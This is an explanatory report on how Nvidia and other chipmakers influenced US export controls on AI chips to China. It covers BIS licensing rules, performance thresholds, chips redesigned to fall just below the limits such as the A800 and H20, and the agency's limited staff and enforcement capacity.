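# How chipmakers and cloud companies shaped US export controls on AI chips

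## The export-control agency, the chips and the rules

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get the government's permission before they send certain advanced chips, or machines containing them, to certain countries and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces these rules. Since 2022 their main target has been China. In the regulation that established the current system, BIS (2022) argued that China's military was using advanced computing to speed up its decisions and to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons, and that AI was helping the Chinese government monitor its citizens.

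The rules fall mostly on a few American companies. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and AMD is its nearest American rival. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy the chips in huge numbers and rent out the computing power. These companies all know things that BIS needs to know, such as how fast next year's chip will run, how customers use their chips, and sometimes where a shipment ended up. Every regulator of a technical industry faces this kind of information advantage. A drug company, for example, knows its drug better than the officials who approve it. The dispute over AI chips is about how the advantage affected the rules. BIS may have asked the companies and then made up its own mind, or it may have had no other way of finding out.

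### How BIS decides on a license

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. For AI chips, the requirement depends largely on a control threshold, such as a set level of computing performance. The exporter must apply if the chip meets or exceeds it. A company that is unsure how the rules treat its product can ask BIS to classify it. BIS has 14 days to answer under *Part 750*, its regulation on processing applications.

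Within nine days of registering a license application, BIS must approve it, send it back, ask for missing information, announce that it intends to refuse it, or refer it to other departments. Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Energy concentrates on nuclear proliferation. Defense and State both deal with "regional stability", the legal heading under which BIS controls AI chips, so their views matter most on chip applications. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it misses the deadline, BIS may treat it as having no objection.

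When the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides first. A department that dislikes the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Commerce Secretary chairs, and finally to the President. Each appeal must come within five days, and the department's head must sign the later ones. BIS must settle every case or send it to the President within 90 days, but that period pauses in some circumstances, such as while US officials look into the buyer. The governing statute, *Administration of export controls*, also directs the President to rely on the Director of National Intelligence, so others in government may have information that BIS lacks.

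Much of the process still depends on what the applicant tells BIS. The agency grants licenses "in reliance on representations the applicant made", and a false statement voids the license from the day of issue. Officials can consult intelligence and check the buyer before deciding. If they intend to deny a license, they must tell the applicant which changes, if any, would make them reconsider, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. Because the regulations provide for these discussions, contact between Nvidia's lawyers and the agency is not in itself a sign of anything improper.

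### Rules that take effect first

Most US agencies have to publish a proposed rule and collect comments before issuing the final version. Export controls are exempt from that requirement. BIS often uses an interim final rule, which it issues before considering public comments and may revise afterwards. The October 2022 rule took effect in three stages between October 7 and October 21, while the public had until December 12 to comment. For its controls on chipmaking equipment, BIS said the need was too urgent for notice and comment. It did ask the public whether a broader or different control on the chips would be better.

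BIS can also skip comments altogether, as it did with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased the policy on some sales to China. Either way, BIS doesn't publish a draft for public debate, and anything companies tell officials beforehand is said out of public view.

An is-informed letter is quicker and narrower still. BIS uses it to tell one company that a named product or sale now needs a license, without publishing a rule. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) described such letters as rare and said BIS's power to send one to Nvidia came from a provision on goods that might reach a foreign military. Nvidia made its August 2022 letter public in a securities filing, as Axios' *U.S. restricts chip sales to China* (2022) reported. AMD received a similar letter.

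### What the chips do

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, and running it consists mostly of multiplying and adding. The most common AI chip, the graphics processing unit or GPU, does thousands of these calculations at once. Developers train a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

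A chip's computing performance is the number of operations it can do per second. BIS measures it as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. In training, computing performance is often the tightest limit, because the chip can process many pieces of text together and reuse each parameter it fetches.

No single chip could train a leading model in a reasonable time. Developers split the work among thousands of chips, which must repeatedly combine their results before continuing. Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, determines how long that takes, and expensive processors sit idle when it is low.

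Inference speed also depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from and writes to its attached memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters at one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. A chatbot usually produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip reads every parameter again for each token. A chip that reads 3,500 gigabytes a second can read all the parameters 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes far less time. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, so a chip capable of 1,000 trillion operations a second could in principle do the arithmetic for about 7,000 tokens a second. Serving many users together narrows the gap, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. Even so, a chip with modest computing performance and fast memory can be very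 good at inference.

BIS has limited all three quantities at one time or another. To choose among them, it has to guess how engineers will build and run models some years from now, which Nvidia's designers also do as part of their job.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The rules have changed direction several times. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, lists the changes and their dates through September 2025 in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives the timeline of the diffusion rule, which would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the timeline of the newest rule, on Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centers. Nvidia (2025)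 disclosed when the government restricted the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with earlier limits.

| Date | What changed | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nvidia and AMD need licenses to sell their leading AI chips to China and Russia | Is-informed letters | Axios, on Nvidia |
| October 7, 2022 | BIS sets general limits on AI chips for China | Interim final rule | BIS |
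| October 2023 | BIS revises the limits to cover chips that fell just below them | Interim final rule | Congressional Research Service |
| January 13, 2025 | The diffusion rule takes effect, with compliance generally due from May 15 | Interim final rule | Hogan Lovells |
| April 9, 2025 | Nvidia needs a license to sell the H20 to China | Notice to the company | Nvidia |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announces that it will drop the diffusion rule | Announcement | Congressional Research Service |
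| August 2025 | BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, with 15% of the proceeds to go to the US government | Licenses | Congressional Research Service |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS begins to judge sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case, where it had presumed denial | Final rule | BIS |
| November 19, 2026 | Suppliers need a license for chips bound for data centers that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power | Interim final rule | Morrison Foerster |

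The diffusion rule stayed in the regulations after the May 2025 announcement. A year later, BIS (2026) was still issuing guidance on how far its policy of not enforcing the rule extended, and most of the rule's text remained until the November 2026 rule removed it.

Permission to sell chips to China has not guaranteed sales either. The US government began granting licenses for small amounts of H200s in February 2026, but China's government has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's data center chips. In August 2026, Nvidia was still leaving Chinese data center computing revenue out of its forecast.

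The November 2026 rule is also peculiar because, according to the announcement from BIS (2026), the National Security Council (the President's security and foreign-policy staff) and the Treasury Department ordered and wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. A study of company influence that covers only BIS will therefore miss some of it.

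### Consultation, dependence and capture

Officials who write chip rules have to talk to chip companies, so contact between them proves little. An agency consults a company when it asks for information it can check, and depends on the company when it can't check the answer. Regulatory capture means that the agency serves the company instead of its public purpose. Capture is different from dependence, because a dependent agency may be doing its honest best and a captured one may be very well informed.

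The January 2026 rule requires exporters to make some claims that can be checked and others that barely can. An exporter must give BIS the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, and an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must confirm the chip's capabilities on a sample. For these claims, BIS consults the exporter but also has a measurement to rely on. The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity needed for their chips, which no laboratory can test. BIS says it will confirm the relevant certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, and it could question customers or the factories. But much of the evidence is in the exporter's own order books, so BIS comes much closer to depending on the exporter for these claims.

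In the classic account of regulatory capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry typically acquires regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. Governments can help an industry in ways that markets cannot, by paying it subsidies, keeping out new rivals, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. An industry with a lot at stake will organize to get these favors and reward politicians with votes and money. Each member of the public loses only a little and has little reason to find out why. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States where farmers owned more trucks tended to allow heavier ones, as did states where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

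Chip controls do not fit this theory well. Nvidia did not seek them, and it took a $4.5 billion charge over the H20 restriction alone. Capture here would more likely be a limit that narrowly avoids restricting a company's best-selling product, a license that BIS should have refused, or a rule that BIS never issues.

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described a less obvious route in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Agencies have to consider the comments they receive, and courts may strike down a rule if officials ignored a serious point. Commenters don't have to be brief, so companies can send in large amounts of technical material, which officials then spend their time answering. Groups with less money and fewer experts stop following the argument, until the companies are almost the only ones still taking part. Wagner calls this information capture, and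 it can happen without bribery or any sympathy for the industry.

In Wagner's account, the agency has too much information, whereas a dependent agency has too little that it can verify. An agency can have both problems, since one short of engineers is easier to overwhelm with documents. But Wagner's account relies heavily on agencies' fear of the courts, and BIS has little to fear from them because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual notice-and-comment requirements and from ordinary judicial review of agency action. BIS can therefore ignore a tedious comment at little legal risk. If the companies' information gave them power over the chip rules, it was more likely because they knew things BIS did not.

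A rule that pleases Nvidia could result from consultation, dependence or capture. The best evidence of consultation would be that BIS checked the company's claim against a second source, such as a laboratory test, a rival's figures or an intelligence report. Cases where BIS heard a company out and then rejected its advice for stated reasons would also be evidence of consultation. Dependence would be more likely if BIS's figures came only from the company, or if BIS noticed mistakes only after a product was on sale or an outsider had published something. Mistakes that hurt the company would also suggest dependence rather than capture, because an agency that lacks information will sometimes be too strict, and a captured agency has no motive to be.

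Capture is harder to prove than dependence on industry expertise. One would have to show that officials understood what a rule would do, that it defeated their stated purpose, and that they adopted it for the company's sake. One test is whether BIS would have written a different rule if it had hired fifty good chip engineers the year before. It probably would have if it had only been dependent, but not if it had been captured.

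Even this test assumes that the agency's purpose is fixed, but a president can change it. In 2022 BIS justified its limits by citing China's military. In January 2026 it justified looser treatment of the H200 by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI. If the White House reached that view on its own, BIS was carrying out a policy, wise or not, rather than serving Nvidia. If Nvidia persuaded the White House, the company had real influence, but at a level above BIS, and fifty more engineers at the agency might have made no difference.

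## How chips were redesigned to fall below the limits

Nvidia first responded to the chip limits of October 2022 with the A800, a copy of its restricted A100 with one feature slowed down. Chinese server makers were offering it about a month after the rule came out. BIS rewrote the limits a year later, Nvidia designed more chips to fit the new ones, and in April 2025 the government restricted the most important of those chips. Nvidia affected what China could buy by deciding how far below the limits to design its next chip, which it could do without persuading any official.

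### The 2022 test and the A800

The rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two limits, and a chip needed a license for China only if it reached both. One was a computing performance of 4,800, in the units BIS later called TPP. The other was an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting traffic in both directions but not traffic to the chip's memory. BIS seems to have chosen both limits to cover the A100. That chip does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a performance of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its interconnect runs at exactly 600 GB/s.

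The rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could make the A100 legal to export by lowering either figure. On paper, cutting computing performance by 4% or the interconnect speed by one gigabyte per second would have been enough. For the modified chip, the A800, Nvidia cut the interconnect speed by a third, to 400 GB/s, and left computing performance unchanged. Reuters, in a story carried by The Express Tribune, reported finding the figures on a Chinese distributor's website. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second part mattered because the rule also covered any chip that a buyer could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s.

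Nvidia also said that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, so the work probably began before BIS published the rule. Nvidia had known the outline of the test for about six weeks by then, from the is-informed letter it received in August 2022. Within days of receiving the letter, it told investors in a public securities filing that the restrictions covered the A100, the newer H100 and any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. Nvidia declined to tell Reuters whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the A800, and the department declined to comment.

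The H100's computing performance is 15,832, more than three times the limit, and cutting it by 70% would have made the chip much worse. Slowing the interconnect was again the less damaging way to comply. In March 2023 Nvidia confirmed that it had made an export version called the H800, which Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. A chip industry source in China told Reuters that the H800's interconnect ran at about half the H100's rate, as reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban* (2023). Nvidia would not confirm the figure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China* put the H800's rate at 300 GB/s, which would be half that of the H100's plug-in card version. The main version runs at 900 GB/s, and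 specification listings give the H800's rate as 400 GB/s.

The two-part test had a reasonable purpose. A limit on computing performance alone would have restricted good gaming cards, which do a lot of arithmetic but have no fast link to other chips. The test's weakness was the assumption that a chip with a slower link would be much worse for training AI models. Slower links do lengthen training, but by an amount that depends on the model and on how well the developers schedule the work, neither of which can be determined from the chip's specifications.

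### What DeepSeek did with the H800

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, gave the best-known demonstration. Its technical report on V3, a language model released in December 2024, describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran continuously. DeepSeek put the cost at roughly $5.6 million. That figure assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excludes earlier research and experiments.

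DeepSeek's engineers used software to work around the slow links. They arranged the calculations so that a chip could work on one batch of data while it exchanged results from another, and they set aside 20 of the 132 processor cores on each chip, about 15%, for moving data. Only part of this overhead can be due to the export limit, because a cluster of ordinary H100s also has to move data between machines.

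Nvidia could sell the H800 freely for nearly seven months, according to *The H20 Problem*, a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The report also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had been bans on advanced chips, never money. So the controls did hurt DeepSeek, but probably more by limiting how many good chips it could get than by slowing the links between them. DeepSeek coped with the slower links that resulted from the redesign.

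### The 2023 formulas

BIS had changed the test well before V3. In its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency wrote that some chips outside the first limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It said the considerations behind the changes came from open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community, so it had sources besides Nvidia. BIS had also allowed sales of the A800 for most of a year, although the chip's specifications had been public since the first month.

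The new rule dropped the interconnect limit, which, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, observed, was the very one Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around. (BIS's reply to one comment in the same document states that the agency kept the limit. The regulation itself contains no such test.) Two quantities replaced the old pair:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

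Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the TPP formula multiplies by 2. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but that figure assumes "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. BIS counts only the ordinary, dense rate, which is half as much, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying that by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The data sheet already counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so there is no need to multiply by 2 again.

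The second formula uses the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters, but counts it only if it was made with modern "non-planar" transistors, which in practice means manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometers or below. Separate stacks of memory are excluded, but CSET reports that an assistant commerce secretary told a briefing in November 2023 that the whole logic die counts, including its built-in caches.

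BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If an H100 were cut into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, and a customer could buy four of them in place of one H100. But each part would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same as the original's and a density limit would catch it too. Putting several of the small chips on one circuit board wouldn't avoid the limits either, because BIS adds up the performance of everything on the board.

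Why not just lower the TPP limit? CSET's explanation is that a limit of 1,600 on its own would have covered old data center chips and ordinary gaming cards, which the government did not want to restrict. Old chips need more silicon for the same work, so density separates them from new ones. The rule ended up with four combinations for data center chips:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Exports to China |
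|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any | License, with denial presumed |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with denial presumed |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which may object within 25 days |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which may object within 25 days |

For chips that a company neither designs nor markets for data centers, these limits apply only if the TPP is 4,800 or more. An exporter can use the notice procedure for those chips.

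*All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans 2023), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, calculates a density of 6.04 for the A100, from a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimeters. The limit of 5.92 is just below that, so BIS had apparently based a limit on the A100 for a second time. The same analysis lists Google's TPUv4, an AI chip with a TPP of only 4,400, but its density of 7.81 puts it in the upper tier. Nvidia's old V100, with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 2.45, needs neither a license nor a notice.

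The table below applies both rules to Nvidia's chips. The H800 has the same die and computing performance as the H100. The calculation for the H20 follows.

| Chip | Interconnect, GB/s | TPP | Performance density | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.04 | License | License |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Free to sell | License |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.45 | License | License |
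| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.45 | Free to sell | License |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.91 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

All of these numbers are based on the manufacturer's claims. BIS tells exporters to use the highest speed that the maker claims in a manual or brochure. This reliance on the maker is fairly harmless because customers and reviewers run their own tests. For example, Nvidia never disclosed how many cores the H20 has, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that a benchmark result revealed the number.

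### How the H20 fit under two limits

Nvidia had samples of three new chips for China within weeks of the 2023 rule. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, published the specifications of the H20, L20 and L2 and described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density. The H20 was the one that mattered for large AI models. SemiAnalysis expected mass production to begin within a month, but the start slipped to the second quarter of 2024, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*.

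TweakTown lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying either figure, in trillions, by its bit length gives a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. Density is TPP divided by the area of the die, which the H20 shares with the H100. The H100's TPP of 15,832 and density of 19.45 imply an area of 814 square millimeters, so the H20's density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91, which is 9% below the limit of 3.2.

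The H20 had to stay below a TPP of 2,400 because its density is above 1.6, and below a density of 3.2 because its TPP is above 1,600. Reaching either limit would have put it in the lower tier. Because it stayed below both, Nvidia did not even have to notify BIS before shipping it.

A chip needs a very large die, at least 750 square millimeters, to get close to a TPP of 2,400 without reaching a density of 3.2. A chip of 600 square millimeters has to stay below a TPP of 1,920, and one of 500 or less has to stay below 1,600. Nvidia's simplest way to reach the highest legal performance was therefore to disable much of a big die it already made, because switched-off cores still count as area and so lower the density.

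The H20 has 78 working cores by Wccftech's count, 41% fewer than the 132 in the fastest H100, but its TPP is 85% lower. Nvidia must therefore also have cut the rate at which each remaining core does the matrix arithmetic used in AI, to about a quarter of the H100's rate.

Nvidia didn't have to cut anything else from the H20. Since BIS had dropped the interconnect limit, the chip has the H100's full interconnect speed of 900 GB/s, more than twice the H800's. There was also no limit on memory bandwidth, so Nvidia gave it 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Judged by TPP and density alone, the H20 looks only slightly better than the V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, but its memory is more than four times as fast.

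That made the H20 poor for training but very good for inference. In the earlier example of a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters, memory limits the H20 to 57 tokens per second for one user and the H100 to 48, a difference of 19%. SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models.

The H20's advantage depends on how many people the chip is serving. With many users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and the H20 can do the arithmetic for only about 2,100 tokens per second, compared with about 14,100 for the H100. In this simplified case, the two chips are equally fast at around 44 simultaneous users, and the H100 is faster above that. Long conversations favor the H20, because the chip also has to read each user's earlier text from memory. The claim that the H20 was faster than the H100 was therefore true only for some kinds of inference, though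 these were commercially important.

Inference was also becoming more important for building models. IFP argued in *The H20 Problem* that developers now used it to produce synthetic training data and to carry out reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and training favors the successful ones. Newer "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, also do far more inference for each answer. When BIS wrote the 2023 formulas, most of the work in developing a leading model was an older kind of training, for which TPP was a sensible measure. According to IFP, industry engineers could see the change coming almost a year before the government acted on it.

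### Gaming cards, Intel and AMD

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia could export it freely under the 2022 rule because it lacked a fast interconnect, but the 2023 rule put it above the 4,800 limit for chips outside data centers. In late December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090 D for China, with 11% fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700. Nvidia said the new card was about 5% slower in games. The company also told Reuters that it had engaged extensively with the US government while developing the card.

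That last remark reveals more than anything the company said about the A800. It suggests that officials knew about the RTX 4090 D before it went on sale and did not stop it. What they asked, and whether they tested anything themselves, is not public.

Intel went through the same cycle with its Gaudi chips. Gaudi 2 has 24 network ports of 100 gigabits per second each, for a total of exactly 600 GB/s in both directions. The version that Intel launched in China in July 2023 had 21 ports, or 525 GB/s. Goujon and Kleinhans concluded that the October rule appeared to ban this version along with the A800 and H800. Intel's April 2024 documents for the next model, Gaudi 3, listed two Chinese versions with a power limit of 450 watts, compared with up to 900 for the standard model. As with the H20, the memory stayed the same.

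AMD had less success. The 2022 restrictions blocked its MI250, though AMD believed it could still sell the older MI100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. AMD was considering Chinese versions of the MI250 and the newer MI300 when the 2023 rule made those plans obsolete. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that AMD had then asked the Commerce Department to clear a weaker AI chip made for China, but that officials had found it too powerful to sell without a license.

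AMD had not published that chip's specifications, so outsiders can't tell whether it exceeded one of the limits or officials objected for another reason. Either way, the department examined a company's proposal and rejected it, as one would expect from an agency that consults companies and then decides for itself. The rejection makes it harder to believe that officials approved whatever chipmakers brought them, although they may have treated Nvidia differently from AMD, its smaller rival.

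### Evasion or compliance

In HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, CCS Insight analyst Wayne Lam said that the A800 looked like "a repackaged A100 GPU designed to avoid" the restrictions. Fortune (2023) called the redesigns a "clever tweak" followed by a new label. Nvidia could read the stated purpose of the 2022 rule, but in the A800 it changed only the feature that had made the A100 illegal to sell.

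Nvidia usually replied that its products complied fully with the regulations, and CSET agrees that it developed them legally. A stronger defense is that chips take a long time and a great deal of money to design and make, so a company needs to know in advance whether it will be allowed to sell them, and a numerical limit makes that clear. A rule against chips that are "too useful for AI" would leave every sale to an official's discretion, and would probably give more influence to whichever company had the best access to that official. BIS also said that it wanted focused controls that would not unduly interfere with commercial trade. If it sets a limit at 4,800, with a presumption of denial for licenses above it, it accepts that companies will sell chips at 4,700.

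I think that last point can be pushed too far, though, and the H20 is where it breaks down.

Accepting a chip slightly below the limit makes sense when the limit measures what matters. The H20 was far below the H100 on the quantity BIS measured, but above it on one that BIS had left out. Nvidia complied with the law, but that doesn't show that the limit was effective, which was BIS's responsibility.

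Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, tried to discourage such designs without writing a new rule. In December 2023 she told the Reagan National Defense Forum that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it still enabled China to do AI, she would control it the next day. Goujon and Kleinhans had already read the October rule as a message to chipmakers not to bother developing high-performance chips for China.

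Her position was less severe than the warning suggested. About a week later she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, except the most powerful ones, and that her department was looking at the details of its new products. She also said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had assured her that the company did not want to break the rules and would work with the department if the department explained them.

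Nvidia went on to sell the H20 throughout 2024. Commerce almost certainly knew the chip's specifications, which SemiAnalysis had published before Raimondo spoke. It may have had too little engineering expertise to judge how useful the chip would be, or it may have understood and decided that the sales were acceptable. The public evidence does not show which. It is similarly unclear whether BIS misjudged the A800 or accepted it. BIS had every number it needed to predict that chip, but Nvidia was much better placed to measure how little the slower interconnect would matter.

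### The April 2025 restriction

By early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than $16 billion of H20s. IFP estimated that this was about 1.3 million chips, on top of roughly a million already in China. It called for BIS to stop the shipments and proposed two ways to close the gap permanently. BIS could add memory bandwidth to its formulas, or restrict any data center chip that came with high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used in AI chips. BIS already restricted separate sales of that memory, but buyers in China could still get it legally as part of an H20.

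IFP also argued that many of the sales were already illegal. A separate part of the regulations forbids supplying chips for a "supercomputer" in China, which it defines partly as a machine capable of 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within a certain volume. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach this limit, so the buyers would have had to spread their order over some 500 data centers to stay below it. The calculation appears to use the H20's rate of 74 trillion operations per second in a reduced-precision 32-bit format. With the ordinary 32-bit rate of 44 trillion, the figures would be about 4,500 chips and nearly 300 data centers, which is hardly more plausible.

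On April 9, 2025, the government notified Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. IFP's report, which came out shortly before Nvidia disclosed the notice, probably did not cause the decision, since IFP mentioned reports that new rules covering the H20 might be ready.

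With this notice, the government restored interconnect bandwidth as a criterion and added memory bandwidth for the first time. It set the limits in letters to companies, without publishing a rule. They became public when the Financial Times reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers about them. A chip needed a license if it had memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more, bandwidth to other devices of 1,100 GB/s or more, or a combined total of 1,700 GB/s or more. The H20's memory bandwidth was nearly three times the first limit, but its bandwidth to other devices, 900 GB/s plus 128 GB/s for the ordinary server connection, was below the second.

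The H20 was the best chip that American companies could sell to China until the US government approved the much more powerful H200, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Trump administration let H20 sales resume within months. Nvidia had meanwhile prepared another chip, the RTX 6000D, with cheaper and slower memory. Reuters reported its memory bandwidth as 1,398 GB/s, 2 GB/s below the limit. But China's own regulators banned imports of both chips, apparently to help domestic chipmakers, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

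## What the agency could find out without the companies

BIS could read the specifications of the A800 and the H20 as easily as anyone else. But to judge how useful the chips would be to a Chinese AI developer, it needed good chip engineers, or advice from people who didn't work for Nvidia. The agency seems to have had few engineers available. The government as a whole had more expertise, and in 2022 some of its most important experts worked in the White House.

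### Staff, budget and software

The most careful account of BIS's resources is *Export Controls* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In fiscal 2022, which ended a week before BIS issued the chip rule, BIS had $141 million in regular funding and another $22 million that Congress had added because of the war in Ukraine. By 2024 its budget was about $191 million, while Nvidia's charge over the H20 alone was more than 23 times that amount.

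Funded positions at BIS rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that guards American communications technology against foreign suppliers, and nearly all the rest went to enforcement. Export Administration, the unit that writes the rules and decides on licenses, grew by one position, from 217 to 218, while the number of license applications it processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. It also handles radars, commercial satellite equipment and some firearms, so only a fraction of its staff can have known much about AI chips.

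GAO does not count BIS's engineers separately. BIS told GAO in 2024 that it needed more technical experts, but GAO left out the number because BIS called it highly preliminary. BIS also didn't give GAO the model it had used for the estimate. BIS had last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016. By the time of the audit, it could not confirm whether anyone had used the plan after 2017, because the employees who had worked on it were gone. BIS may therefore not have carefully worked out how many chip engineers it needed.

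BIS's software was worse than its staffing. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the systems that BIS demonstrated to Senate staff in August 2024. The core systems dated from 2006. A licensing officer could search for only one company at a time, and in some fields a misplaced period was enough to miss a company that was in the database. To get a complete answer, several analysts ran overlapping searches, exported the results to Excel and compared their spreadsheets. Investigators could not search the text of documents in their own case files. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had found similar problems in 2022, when BIS staff estimated that they spent about 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analyzing it.

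The departments that review license applications had trouble getting information that BIS had. According to GAO, BIS kept its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few people at Defense or Energy could open, and Energy officials didn't always know that a report existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended denying a license just to start a formal dispute, because all the departments then got more information. Defense officials also said they had found seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the departments had agreed on. BIS admitted doing this in five cases, but said that in three of them the conditions only repeated assurances the exporter had given.

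These weaknesses affect some decisions much more than others. An officer who can't search old applications will struggle to check what an exporter says about its customer. But setting a limit on interconnect bandwidth takes a different kind of knowledge. Even a perfect database of buyers would not have shown BIS how little the A800's slower links would matter.

### Leaving compliance to the companies

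The Senate subcommittee began its inquiry because American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. Its Democratic majority staff examined four manufacturers (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments) and what BIS required of them.

BIS publishes advice on what a good compliance program contains, but companies don't have to follow it. They can also ask BIS to review their programs, but they don't have to adopt its suggestions. The companies that ask are usually small firms without a large compliance department. Between October 2021 and May 2024, BIS reviewed the programs of four semiconductor-related companies. None of the four manufacturers in the inquiry had a program that fully met the agency's advice.

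BIS officials agreed that the law allowed them to demand more. They preferred voluntary cooperation because they could get specific things from a company quickly, without writing a regulation. The subcommittee's records show that the four companies did respond quickly to such requests. But relying on voluntary cooperation meant that BIS could lose it. When the subcommittee asked for information about BIS's dealings with the companies, BIS officials repeatedly warned that the request might discourage the companies from cooperating. The Senate staff complained of "a regulator asking Congress for less scrutiny of regulated entities".

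That episode is good evidence that BIS depended on the companies for enforcement, since it needed their goodwill to trace diverted goods, but it doesn't show that BIS let them choose a control threshold. The inquiry was also mainly about Russia, and Nvidia was not one of the four companies. BIS should find data center chips easier to track than ordinary chips, because they are expensive and have far fewer buyers, while ordinary chips pass through distributors in enormous numbers.

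BIS had few people to do the tracking, though. In 2024 it had 11 export control officers abroad, in nine countries. They visit buyers to confirm that a shipment arrived and that the buyer still has it or used it properly. In about a quarter of these checks, BIS finds a problem or can't rule one out. Countries outside the officers' areas got a visiting team only once every two or three years. Exports from the four manufacturers to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, but in fiscal 2022 and 2023 BIS made five checks in Armenia and none in Georgia.

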